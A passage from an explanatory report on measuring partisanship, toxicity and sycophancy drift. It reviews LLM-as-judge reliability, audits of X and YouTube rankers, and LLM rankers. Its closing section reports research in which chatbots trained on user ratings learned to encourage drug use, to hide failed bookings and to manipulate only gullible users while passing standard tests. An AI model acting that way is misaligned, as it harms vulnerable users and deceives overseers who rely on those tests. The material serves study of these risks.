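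Judge models measure partisanship well in openly partisan text. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026), GPT-4o's scores for news segments correlated at 0.92 with the average scores of three trained human coders. The agreement was no worse for segments aired after the model's knowledge cutoff, so it is unlikely to be due to memorised coverage. The classifier in *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News* (2026) correctly categorised over 70% of the articles that human coders found clearly partisan.

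Chatbot answers are harder to rate, perhaps because they are hedged. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), ratings from a panel of three judge models had a correlation of only 0.63 with human ratings of 100 answers. Those answers came from the condition where the models' ratings differed most from one another.

High agreement between AI judges is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because the judges can share a mistake. High overall agreement can also hide disagreement on particular topics. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), two judges' political stance scores correlated at 0.92 overall but at 0.40 on gun control. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed 92% of the time on whether a pair of answers was even-handed, while human raters agreed 85% of the time. But Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political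 bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

Studies conflict on how well language models measure toxicity. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared ten judge models with human ratings of 521 sentences on a scale from 1 to 7. The judges' average scores were off by 0.16 points, compared with 0.82 and 1.03 for the classifiers Perspective and Detoxify. However, a language model had written the sentences. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) used 1.25 million real news comments, of which crowd raters had called 7.6% toxic. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 22% as toxic, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 27% of a smaller sample.

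Yue and Vance measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Every language model scored between 0.10 and 0.33, below the 0.43 of a single crowd rater. Two classifiers trained partly on these raters' labels reached 0.71. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested detectors on a different set of posts, and GPT-5.4-mini did best, at 0.72. A classifier trained on the right people's judgements can therefore outperform a judge model, but neither is better on every dataset.

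Yue and Vance traced many of the false alarms to the word "you". Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". It flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments that contained no "you" and 51% of those with four or more. In chatbot dialogues, the presence of a "you" made no difference. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that the rating format matters too. Changing only the numerical scale in the judge's instructions could shift its average error by up to 0.93 points.

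AI models that judge sycophancy look about as reliable as individual people on some measures. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* reports that GPT-4o matched the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of answers, while the annotators agreed with one another 75.2% of the time. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4's ratings of flattery and agreement tracked human ratings at least as well as two people's ratings tracked each other.

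*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.14 between judges' and people's scores for deference in single outputs. Agreement improved when the researchers averaged the scores for each model. A judge with such low agreement on single outputs might still rank two versions of a chatbot correctly, but an operator shouldn't use it to count extreme outputs one by one.

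Combining judges changes which mistakes they make. Einwiller and colleagues counted an open questionnaire answer as authoritarian only if three judges agreed, and this panel caught 38% of the truly authoritarian answers while wrongly flagging 3% of the others. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), two judges disagreed about 530 tutoring answers, and researchers found on review that 520 were sycophantic, so a flag from only one judge was nearly always right. The researchers also checked 100 answers on which the judges agreed and found that 10 that both judges had passed were sycophantic.

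A judge's accuracy can also depend on which model's outputs it is scoring. In *Sweet Talkers* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash graded GPT-5 Mini's relationship advice more accurately than its own. Published agreement figures are therefore only a guide, and an operator needs people to label a sample of its own system's outputs.

### Why the mean is not enough

Drift often does harm through the most extreme outputs, which the mean describes badly. Suppose extremity in the archive follows a normal distribution and the whole distribution then shifts. Both extremity and the shift are measured in the archive's standard deviations.

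| Shift in the mean | Share beyond 2 | Share beyond 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 0.13% |
| 0.2 | 3.6% | 0.26% |
| 0.5 | 6.7% | 0.62% |
| 1.0 | 16% | 2.3% |
| 2.5 | 69% | 31% |

A shift of half a standard deviation is hard to notice by reading, because a random new output is more extreme than a random old one only 64% of the time. But the share of outputs more than 2 standard deviations above the old mean nearly triples, and the share more than 3 above it rises almost fivefold.

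The mean can also stay the same while the tails grow. If a system moves its outputs one standard deviation left for half its audience and one right for the other half, the overall mean remains 0, but the share of outputs more than two of the original standard deviations from the centre rises from 4.6% to 16%.

Operators should count the outputs beyond a threshold directly, since calculating their share from the mean requires knowing the shape of the distribution. In the earlier example of a reward that peaks, the mean reached 1.0 after ten rounds, but the outputs also bunched together, so only 8% lay beyond 2, half the share the table gives for that shift. The threshold needs to stay fixed, preferably with sample texts that show what lies just above and just below it.

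### Correcting low rates for labelling errors

Tail rates are usually low, and at low rates a small error in the labeller can swamp the result. A labeller's *sensitivity* is the share of truly extreme outputs that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of other outputs that it correctly leaves alone. The rate it reports is

observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

Solving for the true rate gives

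true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a labeller with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 5% of outputs as extreme, the estimated true rate is (0.05 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02), or about 3.8%. If it flags 2%, the estimate is zero, and the flags could all be false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that uncorrected scores overstate low rates and understate high ones. For this labeller, the switch happens at a true rate of about 9%.

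Many labellers are much worse than that. *PersistBench* (2026) checked a sycophancy judge against 50 human labels and found a precision (the share of flags that are correct) of 83% and a recall (another name for sensitivity) of 81%. Those figures imply that the judge flagged 5 of the 19 acceptable answers, a specificity of 74%. It would therefore flag about 26% of the answers from a chatbot that was never sycophantic. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), a word list flagged 0.010% of users' messages as hateful, and only 1.3% of the flags that the researchers checked were correct.

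A labeller can get the overall rate right and still be unreliable. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) describes a model, Zephyr, that labelled 43% of a set of tweets as hate speech, exactly the true share. It had missed 32% of the hateful tweets and flagged 24% of the harmless ones. These errors cancelled out, but they would stop doing so if the true share changed. With the same error rates, a 10-point rise in the true share would raise Zephyr's estimate by only about 4.5 points.

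The accuracy of the correction depends on the estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which come from human-labelled outputs. With 200 labelled outputs of each kind, extreme and non-extreme, the 3.8% estimate would be uncertain by about 2.4 percentage points either way under Lee and colleagues' variance formula, even if the judge had scored an unlimited number of outputs. Raising the number of labelled non-extreme outputs to 2,000 cuts this uncertainty to 0.8 points. When extreme outputs are rare, most of the labelling budget should therefore go to non-extreme outputs, because those are the ones the judge can wrongly flag as extreme.

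The formula also assumes the judge's error rates stay the same across the versions being compared. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that one shared set of human labels can bias a comparison when the judge's error rates differ between models. Drift makes such a difference quite likely, since outputs far beyond the threshold are probably easier to recognise than borderline ones. People should therefore label samples from both the old version and the new. The judge should also score each output separately, because *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) found that models detected harmful sentences more easily when the same prompt contained more of them.

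### Absolute and relative changes

Readers need to know both the relative and the absolute change in the rate of extreme outputs. A rise from 0.01% to 0.02% is a doubling, but it adds only one extreme output per 10,000. "Doubled" can sound alarming for a service with few users, but a rise of 0.01 percentage points means 100,000 more extreme outputs a day for a service that produces a billion. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models reduced political bias by about 30%. The highest scores it gives for two older models are 0.138 and 0.107 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a 30% cut from those levels would be 0.03 to 0.04 points. Readers also need both figures for misconduct rates in tests of agents that write for simulated audiences.

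False alarms distort relative changes more than absolute ones. Suppose the observed rate doubles from 2.5% to 5% with the labeller that has 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity. After correction for the labeller's errors, the rate rises sixfold, from 0.64% to 3.8%. The absolute increase differs less, at 2.5 percentage points before correction and 3.2 after.

### Splitting the results

Overall rates can hide where a change occurred, or whether the system changed at all. Suppose 90% of a chatbot's conversations are short, with 1% of answers sycophantic, and 10% are long, with 10% sycophantic. If each conversation contributes the same number of answers, the overall rate is 1.9%. It rises to 2.9% if the chatbot becomes twice as sycophantic in long conversations, and to 2.8% if the chatbot stays the same but long conversations become twice as common. Separate rates for short and long conversations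 are needed to distinguish these cases.

Conversation length can matter more than this. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), the share of answers that sided with the user rose from 22% to 71% over a conversation when the user asked directly for the model's opinion. Anthropic's even-handedness test covers only single replies and weights every topic equally, regardless of how contested it is. Results should be split by topic because judges can be reliable on one issue and poor on another, as with gun control. They should also be split by user group because a system can move in opposite directions for different audiences, or respond to a party label as Mistral did.

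Splitting the data into groups works only if the labeller is equally accurate in each one. In Yue and Vance's news comments, Haiku's false alarms increased with depth in the thread because deeper replies contain the word "you" more often than opening comments do. Toxicity fell by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply according to the crowd's labels, but rose by 0.93 points according to Haiku's.

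Applying the correction formula with Haiku's overall error rates raised the false trend to 2.02 points per level. The formula divides every difference between groups by sensitivity + specificity − 1, about 0.46 for Haiku, so it also magnifies false differences caused by labelling errors. To avoid this, an operator can have people label outputs from every group it compares and correct each group with its own error rates. Yue and Vance's method goes further by directing human labelling to the comments that most affect the trend. In simulations, about a thousand human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's result.

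## Separating the system's influence from the audience's demand

Careful measurement can show that people are seeing more extreme material than they did a year ago, but not why. The ranker may have promoted the material, users may have sought it out, or producers may have supplied more of it. An operator needs to know which, because changing the reward will do little if users already want the material when they arrive. Most experiments on this question concern recommender systems, particularly those of X and YouTube.

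### Why viewing records leave the cause open

Ribeiro and colleagues collected comments on 349 YouTube channels and found that people who commented on milder fringe channels were more likely to comment later on "alt-right" ones. YouTube's recommender could have led them there. But *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this method cannot separate the algorithm's role from the commenters' own preferences. The paper also cites findings that many video views start from links on other websites, and that people who watch extreme channels tend to subscribe to them.

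*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) explains why more records of the same kind wouldn't help. Records show what people clicked, but not what the recommender offered them or what they would have watched without it. Bots that simply click on recommendations capture what the recommender offers, but still leave out what a person would have chosen without it. If a bot ends up on partisan videos, the recommender is to blame only if a similar person who ignored its suggestions would have ended up on milder ones.

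The effect of a ranker is the difference between what a user sees with it and what the same user would see under some alternative, with the same tastes and the same supply of posts. Whether the ranker appears to increase or reduce extremity can depend on which alternative is chosen. Suppose a user follows accounts whose posts average 0.3 on a partisanship scale from 0 to 1, the ranker shows posts that average 0.5, and the user clicks on posts that average 0.8. The ranker's selection is 0.2 more partisan than a chronological feed of the followed accounts, but 0.3 less partisan than the posts the user clicks on. Much of the apparent conflict between studies of X and studies of YouTube comes from using different alternatives for comparison.

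### A ranked feed against a chronological one

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compares the ranked feed on Twitter (now X) with a chronological one. In February 2023, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each of 806 users' ranked feeds and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from. The differences below are in standard deviations of the chronological feed, and a positive number means more in the ranked feed.

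| Users' rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Partisanship | not asked | 0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | not asked | 0.24 |
| Reader's feeling toward the other side | not asked | −0.17 |
| Wish to see tweets like it | 0.06 | −0.18 |

The two feeds differed most clearly in anger. If the ratings were normally distributed, a political tweet from the ranked feed would be angrier than one from the chronological feed about 70% of the time, but more partisan only about 57% of the time. GPT-4 also labeled the tweets, and its labels showed the same overall pattern, so the result doesn't depend on users misreading their opponents.

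The last row shows that users in the audit said they wanted the ranked feed's political tweets less than the chronological feed's, although Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that people spend longer on the platform with the ranked feed. Demand explains the ranker's choices if it means what people react to, but not if it means what they say they want. A platform could also use these stated preferences as a reward.

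The audit holds each user's list of followed accounts constant, so it rules out the possibility that people see angry tweets only because they follow angry accounts. It doesn't isolate the effect of the engagement reward, because the ranked feed differs from the chronological one in several ways at once. It reorders posts, hides some, and adds others from accounts the user doesn't follow. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and the audit compared each participant's feeds at a single moment.

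In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on X just after the 2024 US election, with accounts run by language models instead of people. They wrote 14 personas from census and survey data and ran 80 accounts for each. For 24 days, the agents read posts in both feeds and decided whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. The ranked feed again contained more toxic and polarising material. It also contained more right-leaning material for both left- and right-leaning personas. Left-leaning material was not significantly amplified overall, and right-leaning personas saw less of it in the ranked feed.

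Because agents with the same persona follow the same instructions, Morosini and colleagues could also test the effect of changing only the age, gender or location given to X. The average effect was close to zero, but individual personas showed about twice as many significant effects as expected by chance, in different directions. A weakness of using agents is that any quirk in what the language model likes affects the comparison between the For You feed, which learns from those likes, and the chronological feed. Such quirks cancel out when two accounts with the same persona are compared.

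Other audits show effects in the same general direction. Li and Gao list studies in which X's ranker amplified low-credibility, emotionally charged and toxic posts. Researchers had found an advantage for right-leaning politics on Twitter before the company released any code.

### Bots that copy real users

Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared following YouTube's recommendations with what real users went on to watch. They selected 125 viewing histories, 93 of them heavy in far-right news, from records of what a representative panel of Americans watched on desktop computers between October 2021 and December 2022. For each history, four logged-in bots watched the same 60 videos in the same order, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the real user's next 60 videos. The other three followed recommendations instead. One chose the top video in the sidebar,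 another chose a random video from the sidebar, and the third chose a random video from the homepage.

The bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan material than the one that copied the user. The baseline gap was 0.029 for the top sidebar video, 0.016 for a random one and 0.047 for the homepage, on a scale where the standard deviation across videos is 0.08. Each far-right video in the first half widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003, so 30 of them would add 0.06 to 0.09, or roughly one standard deviation. An experiment with far-left histories gave similar results. The gap did not grow or shrink over the 60 videos, which counts against the idea that each recommendation leads to a more extreme one.

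The bots also help to explain why, in the viewing records, people who watch several far-right videos in quick succession tend to watch more of them later. The burst was a sign that the user's interests had changed. If the later viewing came from the recommender overreacting to the burst, bots that watched the same burst and then followed recommendations should have watched as many far-right videos as the real users, but they watched fewer.

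In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to watching what a moderate user watched. After about 30 videos, their sidebar recommendations were indistinguishable from a moderate user's, whether the earlier history was 30 or 120 videos long. The homepage adjusted more slowly, especially after a long history, and still offered a few far-right videos 90 videos later. Quick adjustment is expected from a ranker that takes recent viewing as an input, so it is little evidence of what the model's weights have learned from other users' viewing.

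Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that users' preferences mostly determine what they watch and that the recommender, if anything, moderates it. The comparison supports a narrower claim, because the recommender probably suggested some of the real users' later videos and some of the earlier ones that had formed their tastes. The recommender can also supply every extreme video a user watches even when its suggestions are mild on average. If 6 of the 30 videos in a sidebar are far-right, a bot that picks at random will choose a far-right video one time in five, but a person who wants them can choose one every time. For an operator worried about the tail rate, those six videos matter more than the average of all thirty.

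The result may also partly reflect a change YouTube made to its recommender in 2019, which the company said cut the time people spent watching "borderline" content and harmful misinformation by 50 to 70%. Nobody outside the company can now test the older version. Haroon and colleagues ran 100,000 automated accounts and did find that YouTube directed right-wing users toward ideologically extreme videos, but extremity rose only slightly from one recommendation to the next.

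### Changing the recommendations and measuring opinions

A recommender that shows more partisan videos may not change its users' opinions. Liu and colleagues tested this on a site they built to resemble YouTube, using real videos and recommendations collected from the platform. In three experiments with about 2,500 people each, participants watched a first video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose the next from four recommendations, up to four times. A random half saw two recommendations from each side of the debate. The rest saw three from the same side as the video they had just watched and one from the other side. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

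The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Among liberals, the share of liberal videos rose by 6 percentage points, and among conservatives it fell by 12. The experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a policy opinion index from 0 to 1, but nearly all the effects were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions came from the same experiment on the minimum wage, in which conservatives moved 0.03 to the right and moderates whose first video was conservative moved 0.05.

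The slanted recommendations shifted people's choices by 6 to 12 percentage points, which over four choices replaces only a quarter to a half of one video per person on average. Moderates' opinions responded to whether their first video was liberal or conservative, with estimated effects two or three times the smallest the experiments could detect. So a short session can change opinions on these issues, and the slanted recommendations may have changed too little of what people saw to have that effect.

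That explanation doesn't cover the fourth experiment, in which participants couldn't choose what to watch. Liu and colleagues assigned them a sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became steadily more extreme, and again found no substantial polarising effect. The four experiments had 8,883 participants in total. The results are evidence against the claim that recommendations quickly radicalise large numbers of viewers, at least on two familiar issues. They don't show what months of exposure would do, or whether a small group of viewers is more susceptible than the rest.

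### Switching the ranker on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran a much longer experiment on a live platform. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between the ranked "For you" feed and a chronological "Following" feed. The researchers asked American users which feed they had been using, then paid them to spend about seven weeks on one chosen at random. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had started on the chronological feed and 3,759 on the ranked one. The experiment could therefore measure the effect of switching the ranker on separately from the effect of switching it off. Effects are again in standard deviations.

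| Outcome | Chronological to ranked | Ranked to chronological |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Affective polarisation, the difference between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other one, did not change in either direction. The other four effects of switching on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off were.

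A non-significant result alone does not rule out a real effect, but these estimates are precise enough to rule out a simple reversal. If switching off had undone the change in policy priorities, the estimate in the second column would be close to −0.11, which is outside the 95% interval of about −0.01 to 0.08 implied by the P value.

Gauthier and colleagues looked for the cause in the posts themselves, using a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Posts in the ranked feed had 13,212 likes on average, against 2,781 in the chronological one. Posts from news organisations were 58% less common in the ranked feed, while posts from political activists were 27% more common. Conservative posts were 20% more common and liberal posts 3% more common. Conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political content in Democrats' ranked feeds and 5.4% in their chronological ones, so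 the ranker did not simply show people more of their own side. Among activists' posts, however, it did favour the user's own side.

Some people who saw these activists began to follow them. Among users who had started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those switched to the ranked feed followed a conservative account by the end of the study, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. Following an account also adds its posts to the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues estimated that if the switched users had gone back to that feed, posts by conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points (60%) more common in it than in the feeds of users who had never switched. The interval around that estimate is wide, from 2.6 to 15.5 points, because only some participants ran the extension. Users who left the ranked feed did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed, so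 they kept seeing posts from accounts they had found through the ranker.

This could explain the null results from Meta. During the 2020 US election, academics working with the company replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for up to three months. The content changed considerably and people used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. The experiment only switched the ranker off. If participants had already built their networks with the ranker's help, removing it could not return them to the opinions they would otherwise have had. The null result therefore shows that removing the ranker for that long has little effect on attitudes, but it does not rule out an earlier effect from the ranker. Facebook's ranker may also never have affected attitudes, since it served different content on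 a different platform.

The chief weakness of the explanation is that users had chosen their original feeds. Those on the chronological feed were older, more educated and more likely to use X for serious news. The asymmetry remained after the two groups were reweighted to match on these characteristics, but people who deliberately avoid a ranker may differ in unmeasured ways and may react more strongly when given one. The political effect came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

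The account-following mechanism also complicates the earlier audits. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that the ranker influences whom people follow, so over time it changes the chronological feed used as the study's baseline. An audit of long-standing users therefore measures only what the ranker adds at the time of the audit to a feed it has already helped shape. An operator who tests a ranker by removing it for existing users will have the same problem. New users, or people who have never used the ranked feed, give a cleaner comparison.

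Moving hostile political posts up or down a feed can change affective polarisation, although X's own ranker, which changes many other things at the same time, had no such effect in 2023. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a language model to find posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or partisan animosity in the X feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 presidential campaign. For ten days, their software moved these posts up or down without removing any. The effect in this short experiment was small. According to Northeastern University, where one of the researchers works, feelings toward the other party became 2 points warmer on a 100-point scale when people saw less of this material, and 2 points cooler when they saw more.

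### Language models as rankers

The rankers in these experiments predicted reactions from past behaviour. Platforms have since begun to use language models, which can rank posts based on their content. *Polarization by Default* (Pagan, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) reports that X's AI system Grok was ranking both the For You and Following feeds by November 2025. Auditors can therefore no longer assume that the Following feed is chronological.

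Pagan and colleagues tested GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit. In each of 5,400 trials, a model received the text of 100 posts and picked ten, with no information about their authors, audience or past reactions. Under the most neutral of six prompts, "Rank these posts", the chosen posts scored 0.21 higher for polarisation than the pool, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was 0.23 when the prompt asked for posts likely to provoke debate, and 0.16 when it asked for posts that would get the most likes, shares and comments. So these models favoured apparently polarising posts even when they weren't told to pursue engagement.

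The polarisation score may largely measure whether a post is about the news. It came from a model built to classify tweets by topic. The average score was about 0.8 on Bluesky and Reddit, where around 80% of posts were about news and social issues, and 0.45 on X, where 45% were. When the models were asked for debate, their selections from X scored 0.41 higher than the pool, and the share of news posts among them rose by 42 percentage points. A model that preferred news to diary entries, but did not prefer divisive news to other news, could produce nearly the same result.

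The toxicity results are harder to dismiss because they changed direction with the instruction. When the models were asked to select for engagement, Claude's choices scored 0.14 higher for toxicity than the pool, Gemini's 0.12 higher, and GPT-4o Mini's 0.03 higher. When asked for informative posts, all three chose posts that were less toxic than the pool. An engagement objective can therefore have an effect even when it is only a phrase in a prompt and no reactions are involved.

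The political direction also differed from that of X's own ranker. Left-leaning authors were over-represented by 9 percentage points, although right-leaning authors were the largest group in the sample of X posts. A platform that replaces one ranker with another may therefore unintentionally change which side it amplifies.

In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) gave language models a user's viewing history and asked them to rerank the videos from YouTube's sidebar. Bots had collected these sidebars by replaying real viewing histories, and the main analysis covered users who had been watching right-leaning videos. The researchers then computed the probability that an extremist or conspiratorial video ranked above one that was neither. That probability was 0.48 for YouTube's own order, compared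 with the 0.50 expected from a ranker that ignores the difference.

| Model | Instruction to match the user's history | Instruction that also asks for variety and demotes extreme material |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.50 | 0.24 |

With the first instruction, two of the three models ranked extreme material higher for people whose histories already contained it. A method that ranked videos without a language model, sorting them by how closely their summaries resembled those of videos the user had watched, went further, scoring 0.68. Matching the history is therefore a likelier cause than a bias toward extreme material in the models. The third model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did not rank extreme material higher for these users. It also refused 590 of 600 requests that explicitly asked it to favour partisan videos, so its developer's safeguards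 may have affected the ordinary rankings too.

The second instruction lowered the probability for every model, and the rankings still matched users' interests at least as well as YouTube's order did. However, the labels behind these figures are imprecise. GPT-4o-mini, one of the models tested, classified videos as extreme or conspiratorial, and people who checked a sample disagreed with 38% of its positive labels.

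A further test by Ghasemian and colleagues found something closer to the feared escalation. They built artificial viewing histories of moderate-right videos on a single topic, then had the models rank videos on that topic from across the political spectrum. On immigration and elections, the models ranked far-right videos above moderate-right ones. On abortion, they ranked the moderate-right videos higher. If a viewer of immigration videos accepted the top suggestions, their history would move further right, and the next ranking would be based on that history. The test covered only one round of recommendations, so whether these shifts would accumulate or die out is unknown.

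### What comparisons between users can miss

The evidence that rankers amplify divisive posts is fairly strong for Twitter and X. It includes studies of real and simulated users, before and after Twitter became X, with both human and automated labels. The effects are moderate for anger and smaller for partisanship. There is much less evidence that users in general drift into extremism. Viewing records show no average increase in radical content over time, YouTube's recommendations were milder than users' own choices, and increasingly extreme videos had no substantial effect on opinions in a single session. Gauthier and colleagues did find a shift to the right, but that is not necessarily a shift to the extremes, and hostility between the parties did not rise.

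None of these experiments was designed to observe the ranker's retraining. Milli and colleagues took one snapshot per user. The YouTube bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and Liu and colleagues used a fixed set of recommendations that participants could not alter. The seven weeks on X were long enough for retraining to occur, but the published comparison combines recordings from the beginning and the end. If a ranker were becoming more extreme, the gap between the ranked and chronological feeds would widen. Detecting this would require repeating the same audit at regular intervals with the same labeller. The existing audits of X used different samples and different measures of hostility, so their results cannot be combined to track change over time.

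Repeated audits still couldn't show that retraining caused a widening gap, because the company might have edited the scoring formula or producers might have changed what they post. Randomly assigning users wouldn't solve this either. Both groups draw on the same supply of posts, so if the ranker encourages producers to write angrier ones, both groups see them and the difference between the groups understates the effect. Everyone on the ranked feed also shares one ranker, which learns from millions of people outside the experiment. The browser extension described in ProMarket hid toxic posts from a few hundred users, which could test whether the platforms adapted to those individuals but removed almost nothing from the data that trained the shared models.

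To isolate the effect of retraining, a researcher needs several copies of a ranker, each learning only from its own users. D'Ignazi and colleagues did this on a small scale with separate popularity rankings. Those rankings used only clicks and likes, and the experiment measured what people chose to read rather than what they came to believe. A platform could run the same experiment with copies of its real model. It would have to keep each copy's training data separate for months, and preferably assign whole countries or communities to a copy, so that producers respond to the ranker their own audience uses.

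## Deciding whether users' feedback may train a chatbot

A platform can't personalise a feed without learning from its users' behaviour. A chatbot's developer has more choice, because it can train the model on paid annotators' judgements and use thumbs-up ratings only to measure how much people like the result. It can also decide separately, for each signal and each kind of conversation, whether to use the feedback for training.

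### Users and paid annotators

Annotators compare answers under written guidelines, often to questions that someone else wrote, and have to guess what that person wanted. Users rate the current model's answers to their own questions, so they know what they wanted. Their ratings are also free, so a developer can keep training without paying for new labels.

The ratings have other weaknesses. A thumbs-up applies to a single answer, with no alternative for comparison, and most answers get no rating. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on heart reactions from Meta's users. Besides favouring farewells, the model gave lower scores to justified refusals, since people rarely leave a heart on a refusal, and it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. Filtering unsafe examples out of its training data barely reduced the bias against refusals.

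A bigger problem is that the chatbot can influence the people who rate it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, give several reasons users might reward a harmful answer. Many people like having their views confirmed. Users also rate an answer before its consequences appear and can't see everything the chatbot did, such as a booking request that failed. A few may reward harmful answers on purpose.

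Annotators have some of these weaknesses too. But a model in training usually has no information about the annotator who will rate it, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. When users' feedback trains the model, it has the conversation so far and sometimes notes from earlier ones, so it can learn what works on each kind of person.

Users also rate answers to their own questions. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that training on these ratings makes a chatbot more sycophantic. Someone who believes a false claim is likely to ask questions that assume it and to mark down answers that correct it. An independent annotator is less likely to share the belief. The conjecture is plausible, but they did not test it.

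### Training on simulated approval

Meta's test of hearts covered one round of feedback. Williams and colleagues ran many rounds. In each round, a chatbot talked with a second language model that played the user and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot on both sets with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that needs only answers marked good or bad, not pairs of answers to compare. The updated chatbot held the next round of conversations, and training continued until ratings stopped rising.

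The researchers built four settings in which they expected trouble.

| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful urge, such as drug use or theft | Encourage the urge |
| Booking help | Not admitting that the booking tool had failed | Claim success, ignore the error, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky action | The user taking the action and enjoying it | Play down the risks, so that more users took the action |
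| Political questions | Agreement with the user's politics | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The main experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. At first it gave some bad advice and often agreed with users' political views, but otherwise caused few problems. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training went on. The trained chatbot encouraged a chef who had survived an overdose to take heroin before a critic's visit, and told a transplant patient that skipping a dose of medication would probably make little difference. Gemma 2 models of three sizes also learned harmful strategies.

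In these first runs, every simulated user gave exploitable feedback, which is unrealistic for therapy-style talk because many real users would prefer honest advice. Williams and colleagues then made only a fraction of users exploitable and gave the chatbot a short profile of each person, which described exploitable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. For example, a restaurant owner who shouted at staff got help managing stress if his profile described him as open to feedback, and advice to shout more if it described him as suggestible.

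Made-up ratings show why such a small group can matter. Suppose the exploitable 2% of users rate harmful encouragement 9 and good advice 5, while everyone else rates them 2 and 8. A chatbot that gives everyone good advice averages 7.94, and one that encourages only the exploitable users averages 8.02. An operator would hardly notice the difference, but those 9s are the highest ratings in the data. If the operator trains on the best-rated sixteenth of conversations, 2% of users could eventually supply almost a third of the positive examples.

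Deleting words like "gullible" from the profiles wouldn't be enough. In further tests, half the users were exploitable, and the researchers changed the clue that distinguished them. When exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue, the chatbot learned to target the exploitable users even faster. When the two groups' first messages differed only subtly or not at all, it could still use their second messages to tell many of them apart, though with more mistakes. In that case, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of conversations with the rest.

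### Tests and filters that missed the harm

Williams and colleagues ran the trained chatbots through two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. Higher scores are worse.

| Chatbot | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback on users' work | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy-style talk, all users exploitable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy-style talk, 2% exploitable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
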